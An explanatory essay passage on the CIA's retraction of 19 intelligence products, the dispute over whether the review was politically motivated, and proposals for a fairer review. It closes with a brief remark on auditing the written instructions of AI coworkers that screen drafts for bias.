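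The agency says the 19 products fell short of the tradecraft standards and weren't independent of political considerations. It released redacted versions of three, which covered women's role in recruiting for white violent extremism (2021), pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa (2015) and shortages of contraceptives during the pandemic (2020). Ratcliffe said that the CIA had a duty to correct the record when it found that rigour had been compromised. According to CNN's *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards* (2026), Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the decision and said he had been sending such reports back for years because they contained "no intelligence".

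Critics thought the review was political. President Trump had named new board members in February 2025, including Devin Nunes, a former Republican congressman, and Katie Miller, the wife of a Trump adviser, according to The Signal's *CIA retracts intelligence reports, citing political bias* (2026). Sen. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, argued in his office's *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products* (2026) that intelligence professionals should make such judgements. Lawfare's *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics* describes the withdrawn analysis as apparently sound. The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem* says that several former intelligence officials who read the three released reports questioned the CIA's reasons, and warns that analysts may learn from the retractions which conclusions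 are acceptable.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute for all 19 products, because they can read only three, with parts removed. The CIA also didn't specify in its announcement which standards each product broke. Cotton's complaint differs from the agency's. A report on contraceptive shortages could be politically unbiased and still fall short of ICD 203 because it is of little use to officials.

But the case does show that separating evaluators from producers doesn't ensure that the evaluators are free of political influence. The board's members were separate from the analysts whose work they judged, but they owed their positions to a president with a political interest in what the CIA publishes. The internal review doesn't remove this concern, because the same president had chosen Ellis and Ratcliffe. If Ellis's reviewers also knew which products the board had picked out, their agreement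 with the board is weaker evidence than if they had rated those products mixed in with others, without knowing which were which.

The analysts also had interests at stake. Lawfare's *Executive Branch Intelligence* reports that the Director of National Intelligence fired two senior analysts in May 2025 over an assessment of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* (2026) describes a survey in which CIA analysts expressed concern about political influence on their objectivity. Analysts who worry about their jobs may avoid a subject, and reviewing finished reports would not reveal the ones they decided not to write.

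In a fairer review, two panels chosen by different parties could rate the same random sample of reports and record their reasons before comparing results. The panels would still disagree about some reports, but the public could see how often they disagreed and on which standards.

AI coworkers could make political influence harder or easier to detect. Whoever writes a coworker's instructions can decide what it treats as biased, and it may apply that definition to every draft before a manager reads it. A human reviewer who thought the definition was wrong could object or go to the ombuds. But the instructions would be in writing, so the ombuds could read them and test how the coworker treats similar drafts with opposite political implications.
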